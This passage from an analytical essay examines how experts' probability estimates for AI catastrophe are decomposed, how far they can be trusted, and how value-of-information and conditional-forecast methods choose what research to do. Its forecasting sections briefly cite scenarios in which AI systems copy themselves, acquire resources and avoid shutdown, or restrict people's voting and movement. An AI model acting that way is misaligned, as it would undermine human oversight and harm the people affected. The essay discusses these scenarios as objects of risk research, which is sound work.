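Participants in the workshop also favoured comparing the results of several models. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, and Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement potentially more useful than an accurate total. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models were built separately. The economist's survey and the Analytica model both took their steps from Carlsmith's premises, so if the same step ranked first in both, that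 would be weak evidence that the step matters outside Carlsmith's model.

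## Whether the decomposition means anything for an event without precedent

Even a model with no missing branches faces a more basic objection. A sceptic can accept all the arithmetic of variance shares and still deny that they describe anything beyond people's opinions when the event has never happened. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A variance share needs a probability distribution over each input.
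2. If the input is itself a probability, the distribution describes uncertainty about a frequency, such as the share of pumps that fail in a year.
3. An unprecedented event belongs to no population in which it has a frequency.
4. The distributions, and the shares calculated from them, therefore describe opinions and not the world.

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised similar doubts in 1937. In a passage quoted in *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, he wrote that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." His claim is broader than the sceptic needs, since wars and copper prices both have long records. Roger Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to rule out numbers altogether.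 They trace the idea to another economist, Frank Knight, but Cooke says Knight meant only subjective probability and hoped to put it on a scientific footing.

A variance share needs a distribution by definition, and few people would claim that human extinction has a known frequency. The argument is weak where it assumes that a distribution over a probability must describe a frequency, because such a distribution can describe at least two other things.

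### Three readings of a range

The expert in the three-step example thinks the probability of C is either 0.02 or 0.38. On one reading, she is unsure of a chance or frequency. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use "probability" for a degree of belief and "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined. Someone predicting the next toss of a coin gives one number, while someone predicting the share of heads in 10,000 tosses gives a curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call a probability of frequency. They extend this to a risky project by imagining that it is undertaken many times and counting how often each scenario occurs. The expert's two values would then mean that C follows in either 2% or 38% of the repetitions in which A and B have happened.

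The thought experiment is clear enough for a power station, which one can imagine running for millions of years. For an unprecedented catastrophe, someone has to decide what stays the same between repetitions, because the question put to the expert does not specify it. If everything stays the same and the world is deterministic, C happens every time or never, so its frequency is 0 or 1. If the only constant is that humanity builds powerful AI, the repetitions may differ in the century, the country and the kind of machine, and the frequency of C depends on how often each combination occurs.

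On another reading, the range shows the spread of opinion. The values 0.02 and 0.38 might be two experts' answers, or one expert's answers on different days. Singpurwalla (2008) points out in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis* that a personal probability can change with someone's psychological disposition, even without new information. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, drifted between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

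The remaining reading concerns how far a person's credence may move when she learns more. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, develops this idea from the work of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. On this account, a person is unsure of a probability when she knows of conditions, which Pearl calls contingencies, that are fairly likely to hold and would change the probability substantially if they did. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, likewise treats the uncertainty as doubt about a "definitive" number, which a person would adopt as her probability if she knew it.

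Pearl borrows an example from de Finetti in which a football fan hesitates to give the probability that a team will win because it depends on three things. There is a 60% chance that the league will suspend the star player, a 70% chance of a dry field, and a 20% chance that the players will get a bonus. The probability of a win is 0.4 if the star is suspended, the field is wet and the players get no bonus, and it rises by 0.1 for each of these that turns out well instead. The fan's overall probability is 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.078.

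In a variance decomposition of this range, the suspension accounts for 39% of the variance, the field for 34% and the bonus for 26%, with no interaction because the effects add. Each figure is the share of the variance in the fan's probability that learning that fact would remove, on average. The match will take place only once, and none of these figures depends on imagining it replayed. If the fan learned that the star would play and saw a forecast favouring a wet field by four to one, the probability would rise to 0.56 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.063. The football example refutes the claim that a distribution over a probability always describes a frequency.

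### Two coins and a single event

Two coins show how the readings differ. One is fair. The other has an unknown bias and lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, the two biases being equally likely. The probability of heads on a single toss is 0.5 for either coin, so someone who can bet only once has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The coins differ only in how the first toss affects the probability of heads on the next. If the fair coin lands heads, the probability of another head is still 0.5. If the doubtful coin lands heads, it is more likely to favour heads than tails, and the probability of another head rises to (0.2² + 0.8²) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.68. The chance of two heads in a row is therefore 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.34 for the doubtful one. Howard derives the general rule that seeing a head must raise the probability of heads unless one is certain how the coin behaves.

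| What the range describes | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias | One-off event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about a frequency | None | 0.2 or 0.8 | Unclear, because it depends on what an imagined repetition keeps the same |
| Spread of opinion | None, as everyone says 0.5 | None, as everyone says 0.5 | Often wide |
| How far a credence may move | Not at all | To 0.68 after one head, and close to 0.8 after many | As far as the known contingencies would move it |

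The spread of opinion does not distinguish the two coins. Ten people who know the same facts would all say 0.5 for both, even though one coin is much less well understood than the other. People can also disagree enormously without having any doubts, as did the optimist who gave every step 10% and the pessimist who gave every step 99%. Disagreement is useful evidence of what one could learn if it arises because the experts know different things, but not otherwise.

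Howard applies the rule about coins to nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can greatly raise the probability that a similar plant will fail. In the three-step example, if the same unknown probability applied on two separate occasions, a catastrophe on one would raise the probability on the other from 0.036 to 0.105. Such a revision could matter for laboratory leaks, but nobody would be left to use it after human extinction, so for extinction the spread can matter only through what people learn beforehand.

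### The case for a single number

Some authors conclude that experts should not give ranges for one-off events. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (2013) argues that if a person's probability for an event differs from the mean of her second-order distribution, a cunning bettor can exploit the difference, so the two must agree. He then shows that the two layers can always be merged into a single joint distribution that covers both which probability is correct and what happens. He concludes that a separate second layer adds nothing conceptually.

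Wilson and colleagues advise asking for a single probability for a similar reason. A range for a proportion makes sense if the expert can imagine many exchangeable events, meaning that swapping them would not change her probabilities. For a one-off event, there may be no such collection, even as a thought experiment. If there is none, her single probability covers both ignorance and chance, and she cannot separate them because there is no proportion for her to be uncertain about.

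The advice had a practical test in a 2006 bioterrorism model from the US Department of Homeland Security. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the model's event tree had 17 stages, from how often terrorists start an attack to whether anyone detects it, and covered 28 biological agents. Experts supplied a distribution for the probability of each outcome at nearly every stage, and the software drew 500 complete sets of probabilities for each agent.

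Washburn (2008), in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, recommended replacing the distributions with single probabilities. This would give exactly the same distribution of deaths, because the probabilities at different points of the tree were independent and none entered the calculation of any scenario more than once. Likewise, in the three-step example, simulating whether each step happens produces a catastrophe in 3.6% of rounds, whether the inputs are drawn at random or fixed at their means. Washburn thought experts were no more comfortable choosing the two parameters of a beta distribution than choosing a probability, and saw "very little to be gained" from using distributions. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* adds that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value for the decision at hand.

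A further objection is that the second layer is no better justified than the first. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises the question of why someone who is uncertain of a distribution should be certain of its probability. The expert gave 0.02 and 0.38 equal weight, but she could hardly justify putting 50% on the high value rather than 30% or 70%. C's first-order index is 51% if that weight is 30%, and 31% if it is 70%. She could put a third distribution over the weight, but if its mean were 50%, it would reduce to the original even split, and she would have the same doubt about the third distribution.

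These arguments show that only the mean matters when someone must decide now about a single event. They do not cover repeated exposure to the same unknown probability, such as a constant yearly risk, where including the expert's uncertainty raised the estimated chance of surviving a century from 2.6% to 39%. They also do not cover someone who may learn more before deciding. Replacing the inputs with their means preserves the forecast but discards all information about which discovery would change it, which a variance decomposition uses.

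Pearl agrees with Kyburg that no separate second layer is needed, but for a different reason. A model that includes the contingencies already implies how far each would move the probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) formalises this by treating higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations derived from the original model. The numerator of the first-order index, Var(E[Y | X]), is the variance of such an expectation. On this reading, a variance share does not depend on a frequency, and the range for a one-off event is shorthand for contingencies the model could have included explicitly.

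### Some steps do have a frequency

The sceptic also treats the catastrophe as a single event, although some of the steps leading to it may have many precedents. Barrett and colleagues had counts of false missile alarms, though no inadvertent nuclear war has happened. Tadepalli studied an acceleration of AI progress that has not occurred, but could use data on how quickly AI systems had improved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had measured how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks. By that measure, the length of task that the best AI systems could complete half the time had doubled every four to seven months.

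Having reference classes for some steps does not make the whole estimate empirical. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide routes to an AI catastrophe into transitions, such as the spread of harm, failed intervention and failed recovery. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence, and that support for one does not automatically extend to the whole route. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

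A single chart often combines shares that should be read differently. In the nuclear model, more records could narrow the range for the rate of false alarms, but the range for a leader's decision to launch in a crisis reflected only a lack of evidence. If both appear as shares of the same total, a reader may assume that the uncertainty about the launch decision was measured too. Labelling each input with the basis of its range would prevent this with very little effort.

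### What the variance of the estimate leaves out

All the variance shares so far divide uncertainty about the estimate. Most people care more about whether the catastrophe will happen. The catastrophe is a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.036, so its variance is 0.036 × 0.964 = 0.0347, while the variance of the estimate is only 0.00247.

Suppose the inputs are objective chances, so that C has a chance of either 0.02 or 0.38 of following A and B. By the law of total variance, learning all three chances exactly would remove 0.00247 / 0.0347 = 7% of the variance of the outcome. The other 93% is randomness that would remain even then. C's first-order index of 43% therefore means that C accounts for 43% of that 7%, or 3% of the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe happens.

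Knowing the inputs removes a smaller proportion of the outcome's variance as the event gets rarer. If both values of C were a tenth as large, the estimate would fall to 0.0036 and its variance shares would not change, because the coefficients of variation would be the same. But knowing all three inputs would then remove only 0.7% of the outcome's variance.

Learning whether a step actually happens is more informative than learning its probability:

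| Step | Variance of the outcome removed by learning the step's probability | Variance of the outcome removed by learning whether the step happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| B | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| C | 3.0% | 14.9% |

Each figure in the right-hand column is the odds of the catastrophe divided by the odds of the step. For C, these are 0.036 / 0.964 = 0.037 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which gives 14.9%. The formula uses only means, so the expert's ranges don't affect the result. If she narrowed C's range to 0.15–0.25, C's figure in the middle column would fall from 3.0% to 0.2%, but the 14.9% would stay the same. Howard proves a related result about decisions, that knowing whether the event will occur is always worth at least as much as knowing its definitive number.

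The right-hand column assumes that someone can observe each step separately, and so could find out whether C would happen without waiting for A and B. This is plausible if C is the failure of a safeguard that engineers can test in advance, but wrong if C can only happen after A and B. In that case, learning whether B happens also reveals whether A did, and removes 17% of the variance. Learning whether C happens removes all of it, because C is then the catastrophe.

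Washburn found the same omission in the bioterrorism charts. Their vertical bars showed how unsure the experts were about expected deaths from each agent, but left out the variation due to chance. For a reader worried about a very large attack, the bars were too short, especially for infectious diseases, whose death tolls vary most. Tadepalli's analysis avoids the problem because its six inputs are rates of progress rather than probabilities. Those rates fully determine the model's outcome, so the shares describe whether the acceleration happens.

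### Who chooses the contingencies?

The right-hand column also exposes a difficulty with Pearl's account. If someone treats the occurrence of each step as a contingency, each input is either 0 or 1, and the standard product formula gives first-order indices of 2.5%, 8.7% and 14.9%, with 74% for interaction. The expert's own ranges gave first-order indices of 6%, 23% and 43%. The two cases have the same model, means and probability of catastrophe, and differ only in the list of things she might learn.

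Pearl reports de Finetti's warning that one can fabricate any spread by choosing the contingencies cleverly. He imagines a hidden bell that rings if and only if a coin lands heads. If the bell counted as a contingency, the probability of heads would be 1 if it rang and 0 if it didn't, and nobody could be confident in 0.5 even for an ordinary coin. Pearl therefore admits only causes of the event, not its consequences, and leaves out causes too fine-grained for anyone to discuss or observe in ordinary circumstances, such as the coin's exact speed and spin.

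The rule clearly excludes consequences of the catastrophe but allows steps, because they are causes, so the level of detail is a matter of judgement. An analyst can sensibly use either list, but has to state which one the ranges refer to.

A range can be meaningful even if the expert cannot find out about the contingencies behind it and no feasible study would narrow it. Pearl considers a patient with a 10% probability of stomach cancer who refuses to answer a doctor's questions. The doctor's belief will not change because the patient won't answer, but that does not make the 10% figure any better founded.

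Asking the expert what would change her estimates can change the ranking. Suppose she can name conditions that would move her estimate for C to 0.10 or 0.30, but none that would move it to 0.02 or 0.38. C's first-order index would then fall from 43% to 25%, and B's would rise from 23% to 44%. If she can't name any conditions, her range may reflect only discomfort with giving a number.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the probabilities

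The best-known criticism of using these estimates in government is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think all three methods fail for extinction by AI.

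Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics shows roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable record or theory, so forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

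They argue that a good record on other questions does not help much, because no scoring rule adequately penalizes someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

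That conclusion is too strong. In their example the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about events that are not rare, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. Roughly 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events expects about three of them to happen, and if she is right, the chance that none does is only 5%. The harder problem is finding 300 resolved questions that resemble the loss of control over AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that.

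Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, so the podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses their point when it dismisses their essay as a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology. Kaplan and Garrick explain what such a probability means by using a draw from 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone has a 632-in-1,000 chance of drawing a number up to 632, and she can compare her confidence in a horse, or in anything else, with her confidence in that draw. The comparison gives her probability a meaning, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for.

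A better reply is that ignorance affects every option. Critics of WASH-1400 argued that no list of accidents is ever complete, so nobody should trust the study or build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about lists but answered that the alternatives to reactors would have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but as one reader commented under their essay, it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why policies should not also have to help if it is high.

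Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a principle about legitimate government, and better forecasting would not settle whether it should apply when the possible harm is irreversible. Someone who rejects the principle can accept nearly everything they say about the quality of the estimates and still favour restrictions.

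Another commenter pointed out that the probability of an asteroid impact is well defined without any human response, whereas AI risk has no obvious baseline without safety measures. AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. In a layered estimate, an expert who assumes strong safeguards and one who assumes none are therefore answering different questions at the same step, and a variance decomposition would count the resulting difference in their estimates as uncertainty about that step.

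Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against quoting a total such as 5% as though it were a measurement. Their case against variance shares is less direct, because experts could badly overestimate all three steps without changing the shares, as long as they overestimated the ranges in proportion. But the ranges come from the same experts and are no better justified than the totals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy, because people can check them and a good record on some milestones is evidence that forecasts of others are reliable. A layered estimate can benefit from this if some of its early steps are such milestones.

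### Which claims survive

Under each reading, C's first-order index of 43% supports a different claim:

| Reading of the ranges | Meaning of the 43% | Does it hold for an event without precedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain frequency | Measuring how often C follows A and B would remove 43% of the variance in the catastrophe's frequency, on average | Only if there is a population in which to measure C |
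| Spread of opinion | If the panel came to agree about C, 43% of the variance in its estimates would disappear, on average | Yes, but it is a fact about the panel |
| Movable credence | Learning the conditions that bear on C would remove 43% of the variance in the expert's estimate, on average | Yes, if she can name the conditions and say how likely they are |

A chart based on the spread of expert opinion is a legitimate survey result and can show where debate should concentrate, but the sceptic is right that it doesn't describe the danger itself. Even as a survey result, it is sound only if the simulation keeps each expert's answers together.

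The sceptic's conclusion does not follow if the ranges describe how far the expert would change her probabilities on learning particular facts. The ranges are still opinions about what those facts would imply, but people can argue about them and sometimes check them. If the expert says that a certain test result would raise her probability of C from 0.2 to 0.3, and she stays at 0.2 when that result arrives, her range was too wide. The tournament gives some reason to expect this, since months of argument changed few minds. An analyst who records the predicted changes in advance can at least find out which experts make them.

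## Using the analysis to choose what to find out

The expert in the three-step example wanted to trace her uncertainty because she was about to pay for research. C has the largest first-order index, 43%, but that alone does not make it the best step to study. The index assumes that research would reveal C's probability exactly, and it does not account for what she would do with the answer. If C is a leader's decision to launch missiles in a crisis, research may be unable to narrow the range of its probability much. And if she would take the same precautions whether the probability was 0.02 or 0.38, knowing it would not help her. The same doubts apply to the health economist's advice to study containment.

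### The expected value of perfect information

Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, describes software for calculating it that accompanies a textbook on health economics. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected loss from the best decision available now, minus the expected loss if the decision-maker could learn the truth first:

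EVPI = min E[loss] − E[min loss]

The first term uses the one decision with the lowest expected loss. The second uses the best decision for each possible truth and averages the resulting losses. If the decision-maker would learn only one input, the quantity is usually called the expected value of partial perfect information.

Suppose a safeguard would remove the whole risk and costs 0.02 of the loss at stake, for example $20 billion to prevent a loss of $1 trillion. Without the safeguard, the expert expects to lose 0.036, so she should buy it. Learning about an input can help her only if the answer might lower her estimate below 0.02, because she could then save the money:

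| What she learns | If the input is low | If the input is high | Average loss | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.0200 | – |
| A | Estimate 0.024: buy, lose 0.02 | Estimate 0.048: buy, lose 0.02 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| B | Estimate 0.012: don't buy, lose 0.012 | Estimate 0.060: buy, lose 0.02 | 0.0160 | 0.0040 |
| C | Estimate 0.0036: don't buy, lose 0.0036 | Estimate 0.0684: buy, lose 0.02 | 0.0118 | 0.0082 |

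With $1 trillion at stake, she should pay at most $8.2 billion for a study of C alone, $4 billion for a study of B, and nothing for a study of A.

If the safeguard costs only 0.01, she still skips it when C is low and expects to lose 0.0036, but she buys it when C is high and loses 0.01. The average is 0.0068, so learning C is worth 0.01 − 0.0068 = 0.0032. Learning B is worth nothing, though its variance share is still 23%, because even the low value of B leaves the estimate at 0.012 and she would buy the safeguard either way.

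Repeating the calculation for other prices shows how much the answer depends on the decision:

| Cost of the safeguard | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0082 | 0.0088 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0092 | 0.0160 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 |

If the safeguard costs 0.08, learning any one input would not lead her to buy it, so an analyst who valued the inputs one at a time would cancel all the research. But if all three inputs turned out to be high, the risk would be 0.152 and the safeguard would be well worth buying. Learning B and C together is worth 0.0085, nearly as much as learning all three.

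The first row matters for extinction because people don't agree on how bad extinction would be. If the expert puts a safeguard's cost at 0.02 of the loss, someone who thinks the loss is ten times as bad would put it at 0.002. That person would buy the safeguard whatever a study of C found, so the study wouldn't help them decide. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which research is worth doing.

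Ranking the inputs by the value of learning them can also give a different order from ranking them by variance share. In the version of the example where A is 0.9 if a disputed mechanism works and 0.001 if it doesn't, A's first-order index is 6% and B's is 23%. With a safeguard that costs 0.01, learning A is worth 0.0010, because there is a 10% chance that the mechanism doesn't work, in which case the expert can skip the safeguard and save almost its whole cost. Learning B is worth nothing, because even a low B would leave her estimate at 0.016, which is still above the cost of the safeguard.

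Real studies are rarely conclusive. Suppose a study of C gives the right answer, high or low, 80% of the time, and the safeguard costs 0.02. After a "low" result, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.0684 + 0.8 × 0.0036 = 0.0166, so she would skip the safeguard and be only 0.0034 better off. She has an even chance of getting this result, so the study is worth 0.0017, less than half as much as a conclusive study of B. A study that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a "low" result would leave the estimate at 0.023, above the cost of the safeguard. That study would still reduce the variance by an expected 7%.

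### Conditional trees

These calculations need a specific decision with a price, which few estimates of catastrophic risk have. The Forecasting Research Institute instead scores a near-term question by how far its answer is expected to move a forecast of a distant outcome. With c for a "yes" answer to the question and U for the outcome, the score is:

```
Score   = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

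D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the relative information that the classical model uses to score experts. It is zero if the answer leaves the forecast unchanged. The institute then divides the score by the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer would reveal whether U happens. This maximum is −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), where p is the current forecast.

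In the three-step example, learning that C is high moves the estimate from 0.036 to 0.0684, which gives D = 0.0121. Learning that C is low moves it to 0.0036, which gives D = 0.0246. The average D is 0.0184 and the maximum is 0.155, so C scores 11.8%. B scores 5.8% and A scores 1.4%. The institute calls this score "value of information", but the calculation does not involve a decision. A gets a positive score even though learning A would not change whether to buy a safeguard at any of the prices in the table.

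In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the score to test a way of finding better questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They did the same for two later dates. Their answers formed a conditional tree, a simple diagram of how each event would change the forecast.

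The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria for a "yes". Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team kept mostly questions that did well, plus two chosen at random from the lower half as a check. The superforecasters then considered these at greater length, along with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. The ratio was eleven for questions about later dates, but that difference could be due to chance. The result is encouraging, though the popular questions are an easy benchmark because nobody chose them for their bearing on extinction. The interview questions about 2030 also averaged only 1.2%, so the answer to a typical one would remove about 1% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

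The ranking of individual questions is fragile. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, among other things. It scored 3.55%, but one of the eight superforecasters accounted for about 3.1 points of that average. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, giving an individual score of 25%. If the same person had given the event a 0.1% chance, which few people can reliably tell from 0.5%, the individual score would have been 5% and the question would have dropped to third place.

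The most informative question also depends on who is asked. For a separate group of 11 experts, whose average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, it was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI (one whose aims match what people intend) in 2070. That question scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters, whose average estimate of the risk was 0.25%.

Scoring questions separately also misses the combined effect of their answers, as with B and C at a price of 0.08. Seven of the superforecasters therefore considered all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. On average, the worst combination would multiply their risk estimate by 10.7, and the best would reduce it to about a third.

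### Bringing two sides together

In April and May 2023, the institute also looked for questions that would reduce disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated online and in video calls and proposed questions that might change their minds.

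Both groups changed their minds very little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were responding more to AI. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap.

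The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of opponents:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
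| Forecast if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave "yes" a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that the institute prefers, the expected reduction in disagreement is about 5%. The gap would narrow only if the answer were "no", which would reassure the concerned participant, and a "yes" would widen it.

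Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a large rise in superforecasters' estimates, and the concerned group from a large fall in the estimates of prominent AI alignment researchers. Such questions score well because the answers would reflect whatever evidence might persuade those people, but they are of little use for planning research because they do not identify that evidence.

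Low-scoring questions can still be worth monitoring. If AI caused two disasters with large and increasing death tolls by 2030, the median sceptic would raise the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. The question scored close to zero because the sceptics gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance. But watching for them takes almost no money or effort, and seeing them could change many decisions. The score doesn't account for either of these.

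Closing the gap may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. If both sides would support the same safeguard, learning which side is right has no value for that decision.

Questions about 2030 may be poorly suited to resolving this dispute, because much of it concerns timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups' median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

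### Expected movement is a judgement too

The score measures how far people expect to change their forecasts, which may differ from how far they will. Nearly all the questions in the adversarial collaboration have deadlines around 2030, so these predictions remain largely untested. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new forecasts once the answers are known, to see whether their forecasts changed as they had predicted. The early results from the institute's 2022 tournament test people's forecasts of events, not their predictions of how their own forecasts would change.

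There is some evidence that forecasts move for reasons nobody listed. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who considered the 16 combinations roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the meantime or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the change. Both studies also began before experts and superforecasters broadly agreed about the pace of AI progress, so the expected movements may be out of date.

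People also find conditional forecasts difficult. Forecasters in the conditional-trees study often started by rating "the event happens and AI causes extinction" as more likely than "AI causes extinction", which is the conjunction fallacy. The survey asked them to revise these answers, but revised answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

A conditional forecast also does not show what effect the event would have. Participants might think strict AI laws would reduce the risk, yet forecast a higher risk if governments passed them, because they expect governments to do so only if AI had become alarming. High-scoring questions are therefore a guide to what to watch, but they can mislead someone looking for ways to reduce the risk.

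Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it can lead an expert to skip the study that would reveal it. Suppose the expert in the three-step example sets C's range too narrowly, at 0.15 to 0.25. Learning C could then move her estimate only as far as 0.027 or 0.045, and she would buy the safeguard for 0.02 either way. The study would therefore seem worthless to her, so she would not pay for it and would not find out that her range was wrong.

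One way to make the decision depend less on her range is to work backwards from the safeguard's price. With A and B at their means, the safeguard is worth less than its price of 0.02 if the probability of C is below 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.11. The analyst can ask her what evidence would convince her that C's probability is below 0.11, and whether anyone could collect it before she has to decide.

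## Communicating estimates that rest on assumptions

The expert in the three-step example puts the probability of the catastrophe at 3.6%. If she reports only that number, readers can't tell how much it depends on C. Adding that C accounts for 43% of the variance would not help most of them, because they still wouldn't know what she would estimate if C proved more or less likely. Other formats show more directly how the estimate depends on its assumptions, but each leaves something out, and researchers have tested few of them on readers.

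### Results by assumption

The simplest format is a conditional statement, such as "if the probability of C is 0.38, the risk is 6.8%". A table does the same for several assumptions at once. This one keeps A at its mean of 0.6:

| | B is 0.1 | B is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C is 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| C is 0.38 | 2.3% | 11.4% |

The table shows how B and C interact without using the term. A reader who is sure about C can ignore one row, so the table is useful even to people who reject the expert's weights. But it doesn't show how likely each case is, and readers may pick the one that suits them. Tables also grow quickly. Six assumptions with two values each need 64 cells, so the analyst has to choose which ones to show.

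An exceedance curve shows the chance that a quantity is larger than each possible value. Analysts often use these curves for disaster losses, and the earthquake loss expected once in 250 years is one point on such a curve. A catastrophe of only one size would produce a flat line at 3.6%, so the analyst has to draw the curve for the estimate itself:

| Level of risk | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
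| Chance that the risk is higher | 7 in 8 | 4 in 8 | 3 in 8 | 2 in 8 | 1 in 8 |

A curve showing the probability that the risk exceeds each level lets readers look up the level that matters for their decision. It also shows the long tail that a single number would leave out, but not which step in the estimate causes that tail. Readers can easily mistake a three-in-eight chance that the risk exceeds 2% for a three-in-eight chance of catastrophe.

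If experts fall into camps, the analyst can report each camp's result separately. In the version of the example with two worldviews, the optimistic one implies a risk of 0.8% and the pessimistic one 9.3%. Their average, 5.1%, is a number that neither camp holds. The analyst can also show what would happen if one camp adopted a single input from the other:

| Inputs used | Optimist's total | Pessimist's total |
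|---|---|---|
| Own inputs only | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| The other camp's A | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| The other camp's B | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| The other camp's C | 2.7% | 2.8% |

C is the main source of the disagreement from either side. Unlike a chart of separate inputs, this format keeps each camp's answers together, but it doesn't show how many experts belong to each camp or what people in between think.

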